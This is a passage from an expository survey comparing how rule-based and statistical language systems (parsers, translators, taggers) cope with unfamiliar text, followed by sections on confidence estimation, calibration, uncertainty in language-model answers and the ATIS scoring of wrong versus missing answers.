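Here Δ is the parser's score on a topic minus its score on newspapers, and w is that topic's share of the words in the test collection. Suppose a parser scores 80% on newspapers, 76% on 30,000 words about science and 82% on 10,000 words about sport. The differences are −4 and +2 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the average domain variation is −2.5. A negative number means the parser did worse on the new text.

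| | Alpino | MST | Malt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on newspapers | 90.76% | 83.63% | 79.95% |
| Average domain variation, Wikipedia | +0.81 | −2.2 | +0.59 |
| Average domain variation, Dutch Parallel Corpus | +0.22 | −0.27 | +0.4 |

Alpino led MST by seven points on newspapers and by ten on Wikipedia. But Malt, which is also statistical, did slightly better on the new texts than on newspapers, and on the Dutch Parallel Corpus it gained more than Alpino did. Over all 23 topics, Alpino and Malt were both significantly more robust than MST but did not differ significantly from each other. So even in this experiment, robustness didn't depend only on whether a parser used rules or statistics. Malt's steadiness is a weak reason to choose it, though, because it got about one word in five wrong on every collection.

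When a parser does better on unfamiliar text, the text is presumably easier in some other way. Wikipedia's sentences were shorter, averaging 13.4 words against 19.7 in the newspapers. However, Plank and van Noord's longer account, *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, found no relation between an article's average sentence length and the accuracy of any of the parsers. It also reported that three sports articles were mostly lists of past winners of cycling races. Alpino and Malt scored very well on these lists, while MST had its worst results there. Sport supplied about a ninth of the Wikipedia words, so the lists probably exaggerated the gap between MST and the other two.

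If the new text was easier for every parser, the differences between parsers are more informative than whether each parser's score rose or fell. Relative to Alpino, MST lost 3 points on Wikipedia but only half a point on the Dutch Parallel Corpus, the larger and more varied collection. The ranking also depends on the measure. By the standard deviation of scores across topics, which ignores performance on newspapers, Malt was the least stable of the three on the Dutch Parallel Corpus at 1.20, followed by MST at 1.14 and Alpino at 1.05. Plank and van Noord reasonably preferred their own measure, since a parser can score consistently across topics at a level well below its usual accuracy.

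Much of the trouble seems to have come from unfamiliar words. With the race lists left out, the statistical parsers tended to do worse on articles with more words that weren't in the training text (correlations of −0.39 and −0.28). Alpino showed almost no such tendency (−0.07). In another test, Plank and van Noord retrained all three parsers without information about particular words, leaving features such as parts of speech. On Wikipedia the average domain variation fell to −11 for MST and −4.9 for Malt, but only to −0.63 for Alpino. The test wasn't quite equal, because they removed word information only from Alpino's statistical model, not from its dictionary.

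The correct trees for the new texts were Alpino's own output, corrected by hand, which favored Alpino. Wherever a corrector missed a mistake, Alpino was marked right and a rival with the correct answer was marked wrong. Plank and van Noord thought the bias was slight, and accepted it because mismatched annotation had spoiled an earlier comparison of parsers on new domains.

MST and Malt used part-of-speech labels that Alpino had produced with its grammar. On a brochure about youth healthcare, replacing an ordinary tagger's labels with Alpino's raised MST's score from 78.73% to 82.14% and Malt's from 75.34% to 80.64%. Both statistical parsers therefore benefited from the grammar they were being compared with, which may partly explain Malt's good results on new text.

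Alpino was far from a pure rule system. In a sample of 536 newspaper sentences, its grammar still allowed an average of 84 parses per sentence after statistical filters had removed the unlikely ones. Choosing among these at random gave 76.56% accuracy, and choosing with the statistical model gave 89.39%, both on a slightly different measure from the one above. Plank and van Noord attribute much of Alpino's robustness to the way it guesses unknown words and falls back to partial parses. They cite Zhang and Wang, who found that a parser using the English Resource Grammar did much worse on longer sentences because it more often found no parse.

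### A surprise test for translators

A translation competition four years earlier had produced a sharper contrast. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes how 14 teams entered systems, nearly all of them statistical, that translated between English and French, German or Spanish. The organisers supplied training text from the debates of the European Parliament, roughly 15 million words for each language in a pair, and the entrants expected to be tested on more of the same. The test included 2,000 sentences from the debates, but the organisers also added 1,064 sentences from 29 editorials. For practical reasons, they made that decision too late to tell anyone.

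Most of the editorials were about politics, so they were not very different from parliamentary debates. Even so, the share of words missing from the training text rose from 0.7% to 3.4% in German and from 0.2% to 2.6% in French.

The organisers scored the translations with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. The average score across all systems fell from 26.63 on the debates to 20.37 on the editorials. Human judges also rated adequacy, or how much of the meaning each translation kept, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). That rating fell from 3.58 to 3.08. The true drop may have been larger, because judges saw five translations of a sentence side by side and tended to rank them, so the best of a poor set could still get a 4.

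The exception was Systran, a commercial rule-based system that nobody had tuned to the debates. It entered four of the six directions:

| Direction | Systems | Adequacy rank, debates | Adequacy rank, editorials | BLEU, debates | BLEU, editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 10 | 9 | 1–8 | 21.44 | 19.42 |
| German to English | 10 | 3–9 | 1–4 | 15.86 | 15.56 |
| English to French | 7 | 2–7 | 1 | 25.07 | 25.31 |
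| English to German | 7 | 5–6 | 1 | 9.84 | 10.78 |

Many ranks are ranges because the organisers had only 300 to 400 judgements per system for each direction, too few to separate close competitors. Systran's improvement is still clear. It ranked in the middle or near the bottom on the debates, but on the editorials it won outright in both directions out of English. From French to English, it was only one of many systems that the judges could not separate.

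The adequacy score behind these ranks compares each translation with the others of the same sentence, so Systran could rise on editorials without translating them any better than debates. The BLEU scores suggest that it rose mostly because the other systems got worse. From English to French, Systran's score barely moved, while each of the six statistical systems lost between 8 and 9 points.

BLEU has its own bias, however. On the French debates, judges rated Systran well above the system from Valencia, but Systran's BLEU score was lower. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU favors systems that use exactly the jargon in the human translation, and a system trained on the Parliament's debates picks up the Parliament's jargon. If they were right, some of the points that the statistical systems lost on the editorials had come from matching that jargon, and their loss would not have mattered to a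 reader of the editorials.

The competition results also don't establish that Systran lost the least. The statistical systems were tested on one familiar text and one unfamiliar one, but Systran had been tuned to neither, so the competition never measured how much it would lose in moving from familiar text to unfamiliar text. That loss might have been large, given that Chandioux could not simply reuse METEO's rules even for American forecasts.

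Two years later the organisers repeated the comparison with several more commercial rule-based systems, using news articles as the unfamiliar text. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) found that the rule-based systems generally did better on news and in translating into German. In one test, judges compared English translations of the same news from five languages. From German, the five rule-based systems each matched or beat their rivals in 49% to 63% of comparisons. The best of the other systems, excluding combinations of several systems, reached 47%. From French, the best rule-based system scored 71% and a leading statistical one 70%. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that statistical translation was strongest where it had suitable text for tuning and the two languages had similar word order.

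This makes Systran's result look less like a fluke. But German word order was difficult for the statistical systems of the time even on familiar text, so part of the advantage of rules in these tests did not come from unfamiliarity.

### Two taggers and the words they left open

The largest gap between rules and statistics comes from Samuelsson and Voutilainen's tagging experiment. Their statistical tagger could leave more than one label on a word, as the rule-based tagger, EngCG-2, was designed to do.

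EngCG-2 first looks up every label a word could have. *Walk* has five, one for the noun and four for forms of the verb. The system then applies about 3,600 hand-written rules that delete labels that don't fit the context. For instance, a rule might delete the verb labels from a word that comes straight after *the*. If more than one label remains, the word keeps them all.

This is partial abstention. METEO rejected a whole ambiguous sentence, whereas EngCG-2 leaves only the ambiguous words unresolved and labels the rest. The user can see which words are unresolved and which labels remain possible, and a later program, such as a parser, may be able to choose among them. But a user who needs one label for every word still has to make those choices.

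It also makes comparison difficult, because a tagger that kept every possible label would hardly ever lose the right one. Samuelsson and Voutilainen therefore compared the two taggers when they left the same average number of labels per word. An error means that the right label was not among those left:

| Labels per word | Errors, statistical tagger | Errors, EngCG-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.026 | 3.72% | 0.43% | 8.6 |
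| 1.035 | 3.48% | 0.29% | 12 |
| 1.048 | 3.20% | 0.15% | 21 |
| 1.059 | 2.99% | 0.12% | 25 |
| 1.070 | 2.80% | 0.10% | 28 |

In the first row, each tagger leaves 26 surplus labels per 1,000 words, but the statistical tagger loses the right label on 37 words and EngCG-2 on about four. In the lower rows, both taggers keep more labels and make fewer errors, but EngCG-2's errors fall by three-quarters and the statistical tagger's by only a quarter. EngCG-2 was evidently better at keeping more than one label on the words it would otherwise have got wrong.

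The statistical tagger could match EngCG-2's 0.15% error rate only by keeping every label it had not ruled out, an average of 14.24 per word, compared with 1.048 for EngCG-2. Many of the statistical tagger's errors must have been on words where it gave the right label a very low probability, so no sensible cut-off would have kept that label.

At 1.070 labels per word, if errors fell at random, about 43% of the statistical tagger's twenty-word sentences would contain at least one word without its right label, compared with 2% of EngCG-2's.

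The experiment shows how much accuracy the statistical tagger lost on unfamiliar text, but not how much EngCG-2 lost. The statistical tagger was trained on 357,000 words of the Brown corpus, and the final test was 55,000 words of journalism, science and manuals that neither tagger had seen. When it had to choose one label per word, the statistical tagger got 3.51% of words wrong on a held-out part of the Brown corpus and about 4.7% on the new text, an increase of about a third. Almost all of the increase came from words it had never seen or had never seen with the right label. EngCG-2 did far better than the statistical tagger on the new text, but there is no matching figure for its performance on familiar text.

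Voutilainen was the main author of EngCG-2, an obvious reason for suspicion, but Samuelsson had developed the statistical tagger's method of handling rare words, so each side had a representative. Two experts labelled the test text independently, without seeing either tagger's output. They agreed on 99.3% of the analyses at first, and after discussion they differed on only 21 words. Their labels were not unusually easy either, since 3.51% was a typical error rate for a good statistical tagger on any of the common label sets.

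EngCG-2's dictionary gave it an advantage that is harder to dismiss. About 10% of the words in the test text were unknown to the statistical tagger, while EngCG-2 had a large hand-made dictionary and a separate set of rules for guessing at unlisted words. Samuelsson and Voutilainen attributed its success to better information about words and their contexts, but left testing a statistical tagger with the same information for future work. Without that test, no one can tell how much of the gap came from the 3,600 rules and how much from the dictionary.

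The rules also took a lot of work. Samuelsson and Voutilainen conceded that a tagger with 95–97% accuracy might well take less work to build from data, although they mentioned a French experiment that suggested otherwise. The statistical tagger also took work, since an expert had checked and corrected the labels on its 357,000 training words. Those words also helped to improve the rules. Whenever a new rule deleted a label marked as correct, someone found out whether the rule or the annotation was wrong and fixed it.

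### Broad rules against narrow data

Together, the experiments make it likely that the statistical systems of this period usually lost more on unfamiliar text than the best rule-based ones. The translation results are the most persuasive because many independent teams took part, nobody could prepare for the editorials, and a later competition supported the same conclusion. The Dutch experiment measured loss most directly but found a small effect and one clear exception. The tagging experiment found a very large difference, but in accuracy on new text rather than in loss.

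These results don't show that rules are inherently robust, since TAUM-AVIATION and the English Resource Grammar had both coped badly with text outside their original subjects. Alpino, Systran and EngCG-2 were designed for broader use than TAUM-AVIATION. Alpino and EngCG-2 also had large dictionaries, ways of dealing with unlisted words, and developers who had spent years correcting errors on real text. The tests probably missed weaker systems too, because a rule-based system that coped badly with ordinary text was unlikely to still be around in 1997 or 2010.

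The statistical systems, by contrast, were trained on a few newspapers, part of the Brown corpus or the debates of one parliament. The experiments therefore partly compared broad with narrow experience of language. Extra newspaper text had improved McClosky and colleagues' parser even on fiction, so a Dutch parser trained on more text might have lost less accuracy than MST did.

The results also suggest that rule-based systems can make fewer errors overall, rather than just replacing silent errors with blanks. Adding the average domain variation to the newspaper score gives about 8 wrong words in 100 for Alpino on Wikipedia, against 19 for MST. Even if Alpino's partial parses had given no warning, its users would have met fewer than half as many silent errors as MST's users. None of the experiments recorded how often a rule-based system gave a visible sign of trouble, apart from the words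 that EngCG-2 left open.

### Neural systems against grammars

Neural parsers are now a statistical alternative to the English Resource Grammar. They map a sentence directly to a graph of its meaning in the grammar's own notation. *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that grammar-based and neural parsers had comparable accuracy overall but made different types of errors.

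Three years later, *Towards Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Graph Semantic Parsing via Uncertainty* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2022) compared T5, a neural network trained on graphs for Wall Street Journal sentences, with ACE, a program that parses with the grammar. T5 produced valid graphs for many more sentences, because ACE fails whenever the grammar allows no analysis. T5 was also more accurate on Journal sentences overall. On rare constructions, however, the quality of its first-choice graph dropped severely, and by more than ACE's did.

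The good graph was often among the neural parser's lower-ranked candidates, much as McClosky and colleagues had found with their 50 best trees. So Lin and colleagues gave more weight to the grammar's analysis whenever the parser was uncertain. This removed a further 9.5% of the parser's errors on the standard Journal test and raised its score to 97.01 out of 100, the highest recorded at the time.

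*Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that neural parsers do better on average, but grammar-based ones are stronger outside the training data and on rare cases. This agrees with the older experiments, but it has a similar weakness to the Dutch one, because the correct answers are graphs in the notation that the grammar was built to produce. The comparison also has to score sentences that get no parse. Scoring ACE only on the sentences it can parse leaves out the grammar's visible failures, which are probably among the harder sentences.

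The rule-based system did worse in a recent test on isiZulu, a South African language that builds long words out of many small parts. *Neural Morphological Tagging for Nguni Languages* (2025) describes neural taggers that label the parts of a word, such as its stem and prefixes, and reports that they comfortably beat ZulMorph, an older system with hand-written rules and hand-listed stems. The suggested reason is that ZulMorph struggles with parts it doesn't list, whereas a neural tagger can guess from the parts around them. The hand-made dictionary, a strength for Alpino and EngCG-2, was apparently the weak point here.

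The neural taggers had trouble with rare cases too. Their best scores were above 90% when every labelled part counted equally, but only above 60% when every type of label counted equally, so that rare labels had as much weight as common ones.

Development effort has probably influenced which systems people build more than accuracy has. *From LIMA to DeepLIMA* (2024) describes the replacement of many rule-based components in a French-developed text analyser with neural ones. It attributes the change to the manual effort that rules require, the difficulty of moving them to a new language or domain, and the better results of neural methods. The difficulty of moving rules is compatible with the robustness of Alpino and Systran, because a finished general grammar may cope well with a new kind of text even though adapting its rules to that text still takes an expert's time.

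Language models may now reduce that work by writing the rules. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 was given example sentences for a single construction, 84% of the grammar rules it produced were accurate for Cantonese and 91% for English. A grammarian would still have to run the grammar and inspect its parses, because a set of mostly correct rules can fail to work together, and a wrong rule can allow a wrong parse or block a right one.

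## Can a statistical system tell when it is probably wrong?

A statistical system can give some warning of its errors if its developers add a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely each output is to be right. The system then flags or withholds any output that scores below a cut-off. This turns some silent errors into visible failures, but it also flags or withholds some correct outputs.

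Developers can score how likely a system's output is to be wrong by comparing rival outputs, estimating how unusual the input is, or training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. These methods all work better on familiar text than on the unfamiliar text where people most need a warning, because developers usually build them with the same kind of data they used to build the system.

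### Comparing rival outputs

A statistical translator considers many candidate translations of a sentence before it returns the most probable one. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, used the losing candidates to score each word of the winner. One of their examples is the German sentence *Wir können das machen*, which means "We can do that". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the translator's list of candidates looks like this:

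| Candidate | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| We can do that | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% |
| We can do this | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 30% |
| We could make that | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| That we can do | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10% |

The translator returns *We can do that*. The two candidates with *can* as their second word have a combined probability of 70%, so *can* scores 70%. The word *that* comes fourth in two candidates and scores 60%. With a cut-off of 65%, the program would mark *that* as doubtful.

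But *That we can do* also contains *that*, in a different place. If the program counts a word wherever it occurs, *that* scores 70% and passes. Translations of the same sentence often differ in word order, so Ueffing and Ney tried several definitions of when two candidates contain the same word, such as allowing the word to be a few places away or lining up the two sentences first.

Confidence scores for single words help human revisers by showing them which words to check. TAUM-AVIATION's revisers had no such help with the French that the system did produce. Word scores are less useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a whole sentence, because one doubtful word may or may not spoil it.

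As with a parser's trees, the shares add up to 100% even if none of the candidates is right. Ueffing and Ney add up only the candidates that the translator rates highly, so the score can't account for a possibility that the translator never generated. If someone says *registrar* and a speech recogniser has no entry for it, every candidate in its list might contain *register* instead, and that word would then score 100%.

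A partial remedy is to score the words with a different model, such as a table of how often each German word translates as each English one. Ueffing and Ney point out that this method needs neither a list of candidates nor the translator's probabilities, so it can also check the output of a rule-based system. The check is more independent, but if both models learned from the same bilingual text, they will have many of the same gaps.

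### Estimating how unusual the input is

To recover P(X), the probability of the recorded sound that a speech recogniser normally drops, one could in principle go through everything a person might have said:

P(X) = sum over every H of P(X | H) P(H)

Here H is a possible string of words or sounds, and nobody can list every such string. *Speech Recognition Results Confidence Measures*, a set of survey slides by Ajorloo, describes two approximations. One sums over only the word strings that the recogniser considered, so it has the same weakness as the translator's list. The other uses a background model, also called a filler model, which represents speech in general and doesn't depend on the recogniser's choice of words.

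The program can then compare how well the chosen word and the background model explain the same stretch of sound. In this invented example, the recogniser gets *doctor* right but mishears *registrar* as *register*:

| Recogniser's output | P(sound \| word) | P(sound \| background) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 |
| *register* | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.2 |

*Doctor* fits the sound four times as well as speech in general does, so the program accepts it. *Register* fits only a fifth as well, so the program rejects it. The probabilities in the second row are much smaller partly because the recording is longer, but that affects both columns and largely cancels out in the ratio. Bazzi's recogniser similarly let strings of speech sounds compete with the listed words.

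Another way to judge the fit is to check each sound separately. Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996) proposed this in *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection* as a way to reject requests outside a system's subject, and speech with stumbles or words missing from its vocabulary. Their program cuts the recording into short slices and estimates the probability that each slice contains the speech sound the recogniser chose. The average of these probabilities over the utterance is its confidence score, and a single cut-off works for any string of words.

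They could take that average over slices or over sounds. Suppose the recogniser returns *tea*, with a consonant lasting two slices and a vowel lasting 18. If the consonant scores 0.1 and the vowel 0.9 (again invented), the average over slices is 0.82, while the average over sounds is 0.5. The caller may have said *key*, which differs from *tea* only in the consonant, so the second average seems safer here.

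### Training a second model to predict errors

Developers can combine many measures by training a second model to learn how much each one matters. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) describe in *Confidence estimation for machine translation* how a team at a 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University did this for Chinese-to-English translation, scoring both single words and whole sentences. The team first had to decide what counts as a correct translation, since a sentence can have many good ones, and it proposed several definitions.

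The choice of definition affects what the second model learns. The workshop used about 5,000 sentences with long lists of candidate translations, giving between 500,000 and 80 million examples. People could not grade that many, so a program labelled them by comparing each candidate with a human translation. In *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, Quirk (2004) tested whether a few hundred human grades would work better.

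Quirk worked at Microsoft with a translator trained on 351,026 pairs of Spanish and English sentences from product manuals and other technical text. It parsed each Spanish sentence, looked up translations for pieces of its structure and assembled an English sentence from them. While it did this, it recorded evidence about how well the translation was going:

- whether the parser found a parse for the whole sentence;
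- how long the sentence was, and how improbable its words were given the training text;
- how many words it had to take from a dictionary or leave untranslated;
- how few pieces of the training text would cover the sentence.

A missing parse was enough for METEO to reject a sentence, but here it is only one of several kinds of evidence. The last item directly measures how familiar the sentence is. If the training text contains *the nurse phoned* and *the registrar* but nothing longer from *The nurse phoned the registrar*, the sentence needs two pieces, with an average length of 2.5 words. A sentence that needs five one-word pieces is less like the training text.

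Six people graded each of 500 translations from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). A translation counted as good if its average grade was at least 3. Quirk trained several kinds of model on 350 of the translations and tested them on the other 150. The best was a simple linear regression, which adds up a few weighted measures. Given one good and one bad translation chosen at random, it would score the good one higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

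Quirk then tried 15,000 more sentences, labelled by a program that counted how many words differed from a human translation. The same type of model scored 78% with a strict standard for a good translation and only 66% with a looser one. So 350 human grades worked better than about 43 times as many automatic labels, probably because a good translation can differ a lot from the one a particular person wrote.

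The practical benefit was small. Quirk used the scores to choose between Microsoft's translator and Systran on 100 sentences, taking Systran's version whenever confidence in Microsoft's was low. Microsoft's translator alone averaged 2.51 on the four-point scale, and Systran alone averaged 2.11. Choosing by confidence raised the average to 2.55, while choosing the better translation every time would have raised it to 2.65. The gain was 0.04 of a possible 0.14 points, and with so few sentences it may be due to chance. Quirk reasonably suggested that scoring Systran's translations too would help.

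All 500 sentences came from the same kind of technical text as the translator's training data, so we can't infer from the 83% how well the warning would have worked on unfamiliar text, such as newspaper editorials.

### Predicting accuracy from the text alone

A user with a new collection of documents might accept an estimate of a parser's average accuracy without knowing which trees are wrong. In *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text*, Zhang and Wang tried to predict this average without looking at any parses. They divided the parsed part of the Brown corpus into 97 samples of about 250 sentences each and ran five parsers on them. Four were statistical parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal, and the fifth used the English Resource Grammar with a statistical model to choose among its parses.

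For each sample they measured the average sentence length, the share of words missing from the Journal training text, and the share of unseen label sequences. A label sequence is three parts of speech in a row, such as article, noun, verb. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as the measure rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

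| Parser | Sentence length | Unseen words | Unseen label sequences | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikel's | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| MST | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| Malt | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| English Resource Grammar | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.08 | 0.81 |

Unseen label sequences hurt Malt the most of the five parsers, which makes sense for a parser that builds its tree one step at a time and learns from the Journal what usually comes next. They hardly affected the English Resource Grammar, because linguists had written its constructions without regard to how often the Journal uses them. The grammar often produced no parse for long sentences.

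Zhang and Wang concluded that accuracy is "largely predictable" from the three measures. This is fair for the grammar but too strong for the statistical parsers. The prediction accounts for 66% of the variation in accuracy for the grammar, but only 36% to 48% for the statistical parsers, as calculated by squaring the correlations. It therefore worked best for the parser whose failures were already the easiest to see, since missing parses can be counted without a formula. Zhang and Wang also report no test on samples that were not used to fit the formula, so these figures may overstate how well it predicts accuracy.

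A measure that does better than any of these on Dutch is perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a model of the training data. Plank, in *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains*, added it to Zhang and Wang's list. Ravi, Knight and Soricut had already used it in a program that predicted the accuracy of an English parser. For a sentence *s* of *n* words:

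perplexity = P(s)^(−1/n)

The −1/n corrects for length. If each word lowers the probability by a factor of 1,000 on average, the perplexity is 1,000 however long the sentence is.

Perplexity shows how unusual a sentence is, information that cancels out when a parser compares trees for the same sentence. Suppose the familiar and alien sentences whose best trees both scored 90% have six words each. Their probabilities were 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻³⁰, so their perplexities are 1,000 and 100,000.

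Plank computed perplexity with a separate, simpler model that estimates each word's probability from the two words before it. She trained this model on the same newspaper sentences as the parsers. Unlike a count of unseen words, perplexity also rises when familiar words appear in an unfamiliar order.

Perplexity was the best predictor of accuracy for all three parsers on the Dutch Wikipedia articles that Plank and van Noord used to compare them, once Plank had excluded the lists of cycling winners. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.67 for MST, −0.57 for Malt and −0.33 for Alpino. It was also the best predictor on the Dutch Parallel Corpus. But on the Wikipedia articles it accounted for a little under half of the variation in accuracy for MST, and only about a ninth for Alpino.

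The cycling lists show how the warning can fail. Their names gave them high perplexity under a model of newspaper prose, but only MST parsed them badly. With the lists included, the correlation stays at −0.68 for MST but almost disappears for Malt (0.04) and Alpino (0.07). A warning based on perplexity would have flagged the lists for all three parsers but been correct only for MST.

Plank also left out two more unusual articles, which weakened the correlation to −0.57 for MST, −0.34 for Malt and −0.12 for Alpino. Perplexity was still the best measure, but with fewer than a hundred articles, a few unusual ones can change how useful it looks.

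### What a confidence of 90% should mean

A score that ranks outputs well is enough for deciding which ones to check first. Deciding whether the rest are safe to use unchecked requires knowing how often outputs with a given score are right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

To measure how far a system is from this, one can sort its outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

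calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help identify errors. If a parser gets 80% of sentences right and assigns 80% confidence to every tree, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for correct and incorrect trees.

Many older statistical models were overconfident even on familiar text because they treated related pieces of evidence as independent. Naive Bayes, one of the methods the Johns Hopkins team used to combine its evidence, makes this assumption. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier sorts hospital messages into urgent and routine, the two types are equally common, and the words *chest* and *pain* are each three times as common in urgent messages. If the two words always occur together, the second adds no information, and the odds that a message containing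 them is urgent are three to one, or 75%. Naive Bayes multiplies the two factors anyway and gets nine to one, or 90%. A third word that always accompanies them would raise its estimate to 96%, although the true figure would still be 75%.

Ajorloo notes that the measures used in speech recognition overlap in the same way. A word that fits badly tends to have alternatives that score almost as well and to make the sentence odd, so three low scores may all reflect one problem.

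One can correct overconfidence after the fact. In *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, Yu, Li and Deng added a step that converts a recogniser's poor confidence scores into better ones. They designed it for cases where nobody can change the recogniser, which is common for companies that buy one. For the naive Bayes classifier, such a step might learn from checked examples that the classifier is right only 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

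The correction holds only as long as the relation between scores and accuracy does. Suppose a system gives every output a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6, and its developers have calibrated it perfectly on familiar text. They accept the outputs at 0.9 and flag the others, expecting 10% of the accepted ones to be wrong. Here are invented results for 1,000 outputs on each kind of text:

| | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
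|---|---|---|
| Outputs with confidence 0.9 | 600 | 500 |
| Right among these | 540 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Outputs with confidence 0.6 | 400 | 500 |
| Right among these | 240 (60%) | 225 (45%) |
| Calibration error | 0 | 17.5 points |
| Silent errors | 60 | 150 |

On unfamiliar text, 30% of the accepted outputs are wrong, three times what the developers meant to allow. The calibration error is 17.5 points, the average of 20 and 15.

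Flags rise by a quarter, from 400 to 500, which would give an attentive operator a hint that something had changed, but silent errors rise two and a half times. The confidence score still separates better outputs from worse ones, since 70% is well above 45%, but the outputs are no longer as accurate as their scores imply.

### A warning with the same gaps

A model that predicts errors has to learn from examples of errors, and those normally come from text that the developers already have. Quirk's model could learn which technical sentences its translator handled badly, but it had never seen a hospital note, so it could not learn how the translator fails on one. A model trained on manuals might learn that short sentences are usually translated well. It could then be more confident about *Nurse phoned patient from Leeds*, which has only five words but is hard for a parser that expects articles.

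Work on parsers offers some evidence that such lessons may not transfer. In Zhang and Wang's English experiment, unseen label sequences were the best single predictor of accuracy for both MST and Malt. When Plank tried the same measure on Dutch, again without the cycling lists, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.07. She attributed this mainly to a different set of labels and to the freer word order of Dutch. A measure can therefore look reliable in one experiment and be useless in another, even with the same two parsers. The result doesn't prove that a predictor would fail within English, because changing language is a bigger step than moving from newspapers to hospital notes.

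Perplexity partly avoids the problem, because computing it takes no examples of errors and a text can score as strange without resembling the training data. But perplexity measures how strange a text is, not how many errors a parser will make on it. Turning a perplexity of 2,000 into an expected accuracy requires knowing how a particular parser performs on text that strange, and the cycling lists show that two parsers can behave in opposite ways. Zhang and Wang hoped their formula would estimate accuracy on new text without annotated answers for it. However, they needed annotated answers for the 97 Brown samples to fit the formula, and it may not hold for text unlike any of them.

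The surest solution is to check some of the new text by hand, and a small sample can be enough. In the invented example above, the developers could have someone mark 100 accepted outputs from the unfamiliar text. They would expect about 10 mistakes if the calibration still held and would find about 30, a difference far too large to be chance. Quirk similarly found that a few hundred human judgements were more useful than thousands of automatic ones.

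From the check, the developers would learn to read 0.9 as 0.7. They still would not have a set of outputs with only 10% errors, because neither group is that accurate. They would have to flag everything, accept more mistakes or improve the system. Someone also has to suspect that the text has changed before ordering a check. Perplexity or a rise in flags may be enough to raise that suspicion, even if neither shows how much accuracy has fallen.

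### Warnings from language models

The same methods apply to a language model that answers questions, with some new difficulties. The model assigns probabilities to wordings, and one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks who the registrar at a hospital is, and the model replies *It's Dr Patel* 30% of the time, *The registrar is Dr Patel* 30% of the time and *It's Dr Shah* 40% of the time. The most probable single reply names Shah, but Patel is the more probable answer, at 60%. A program can estimate the probability of each answer by having the model answer many times and grouping the replies that mean the same thing. Ueffing and Ney faced a simpler form of this problem in deciding whether two translations contained the same word.

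If the replies name a different person each time, the model is probably guessing, and the program can withhold the answer. Agreement between replies is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model may repeat a mistake in every reply if the mistake appears often enough in its training text. Similarly, every candidate from the speech recogniser contained *register*.

Perplexity is little help with a question about a hospital that doesn't exist, because the question can consist entirely of common words in a common order and may look no stranger than one about a real hospital. Unfamiliar wording is a large part of what makes a sentence hard to parse, but a question can be worded familiarly even when the fact needed to answer it is missing.

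To train the model itself to refuse, developers need examples of questions that it should decline. They have to test the model first to find these, because the right examples depend on what it has already learned. The model then learns from what the examples have in common. If most of them involve obscure names, it may start to decline obscure questions that it could have answered, while still answering an ordinary-sounding question about an imaginary hospital. How often it declines also depends on how developers score wrong guesses relative to refusals.

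A more independent warning can come from outside the model. If the program around the model searches a directory of hospitals and finds no match, that result doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. Like a missing parse, the failed search may reflect a gap in the directory or a misspelt name. The model also still has to report the failed search instead of filling in a surname.

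## When is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

Even with a well-calibrated confidence score, someone still has to choose the cut-off below which a system declines to answer. The best cut-off depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than a missing one. In METEO's office a missing translation did little harm, because a translator was there to supply it. In 1991 the organisers of a US government evaluation counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer.

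### The double weight

ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, was a test that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set for the groups it funded and any others that wanted to enter. People planned imaginary trips by asking a computer about flights and fares, and their recorded questions became the test material. Each entrant's system had to answer these questions from an airline database.

Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, describe the scoring. Annotators prepared a smallest and a largest acceptable answer to each question. A program marked a system's answer right if it contained everything in the smaller one and nothing outside the larger one. A system could also return "No Answer". The organisers then computed:

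weighted error = (missing answers + 2 × wrong answers) / questions

The ATIS scoring formula reflected a belief that a wrong answer might be worse than none, at least in some applications. Appelt and Jackson write in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test* that the formula's appeal was mainly intuitive.

The scoring left out some of the cases where declining matters most. In the February 1992 test, 284 of the 971 recordings did not count towards the score, most often because the database had nothing on the subject. Neither inventing an answer to one of these questions nor declining to answer changed a system's score. If a system asked the user a question, such as which day they meant, the scoring program marked that as a wrong answer, which carried twice the penalty of no answer.

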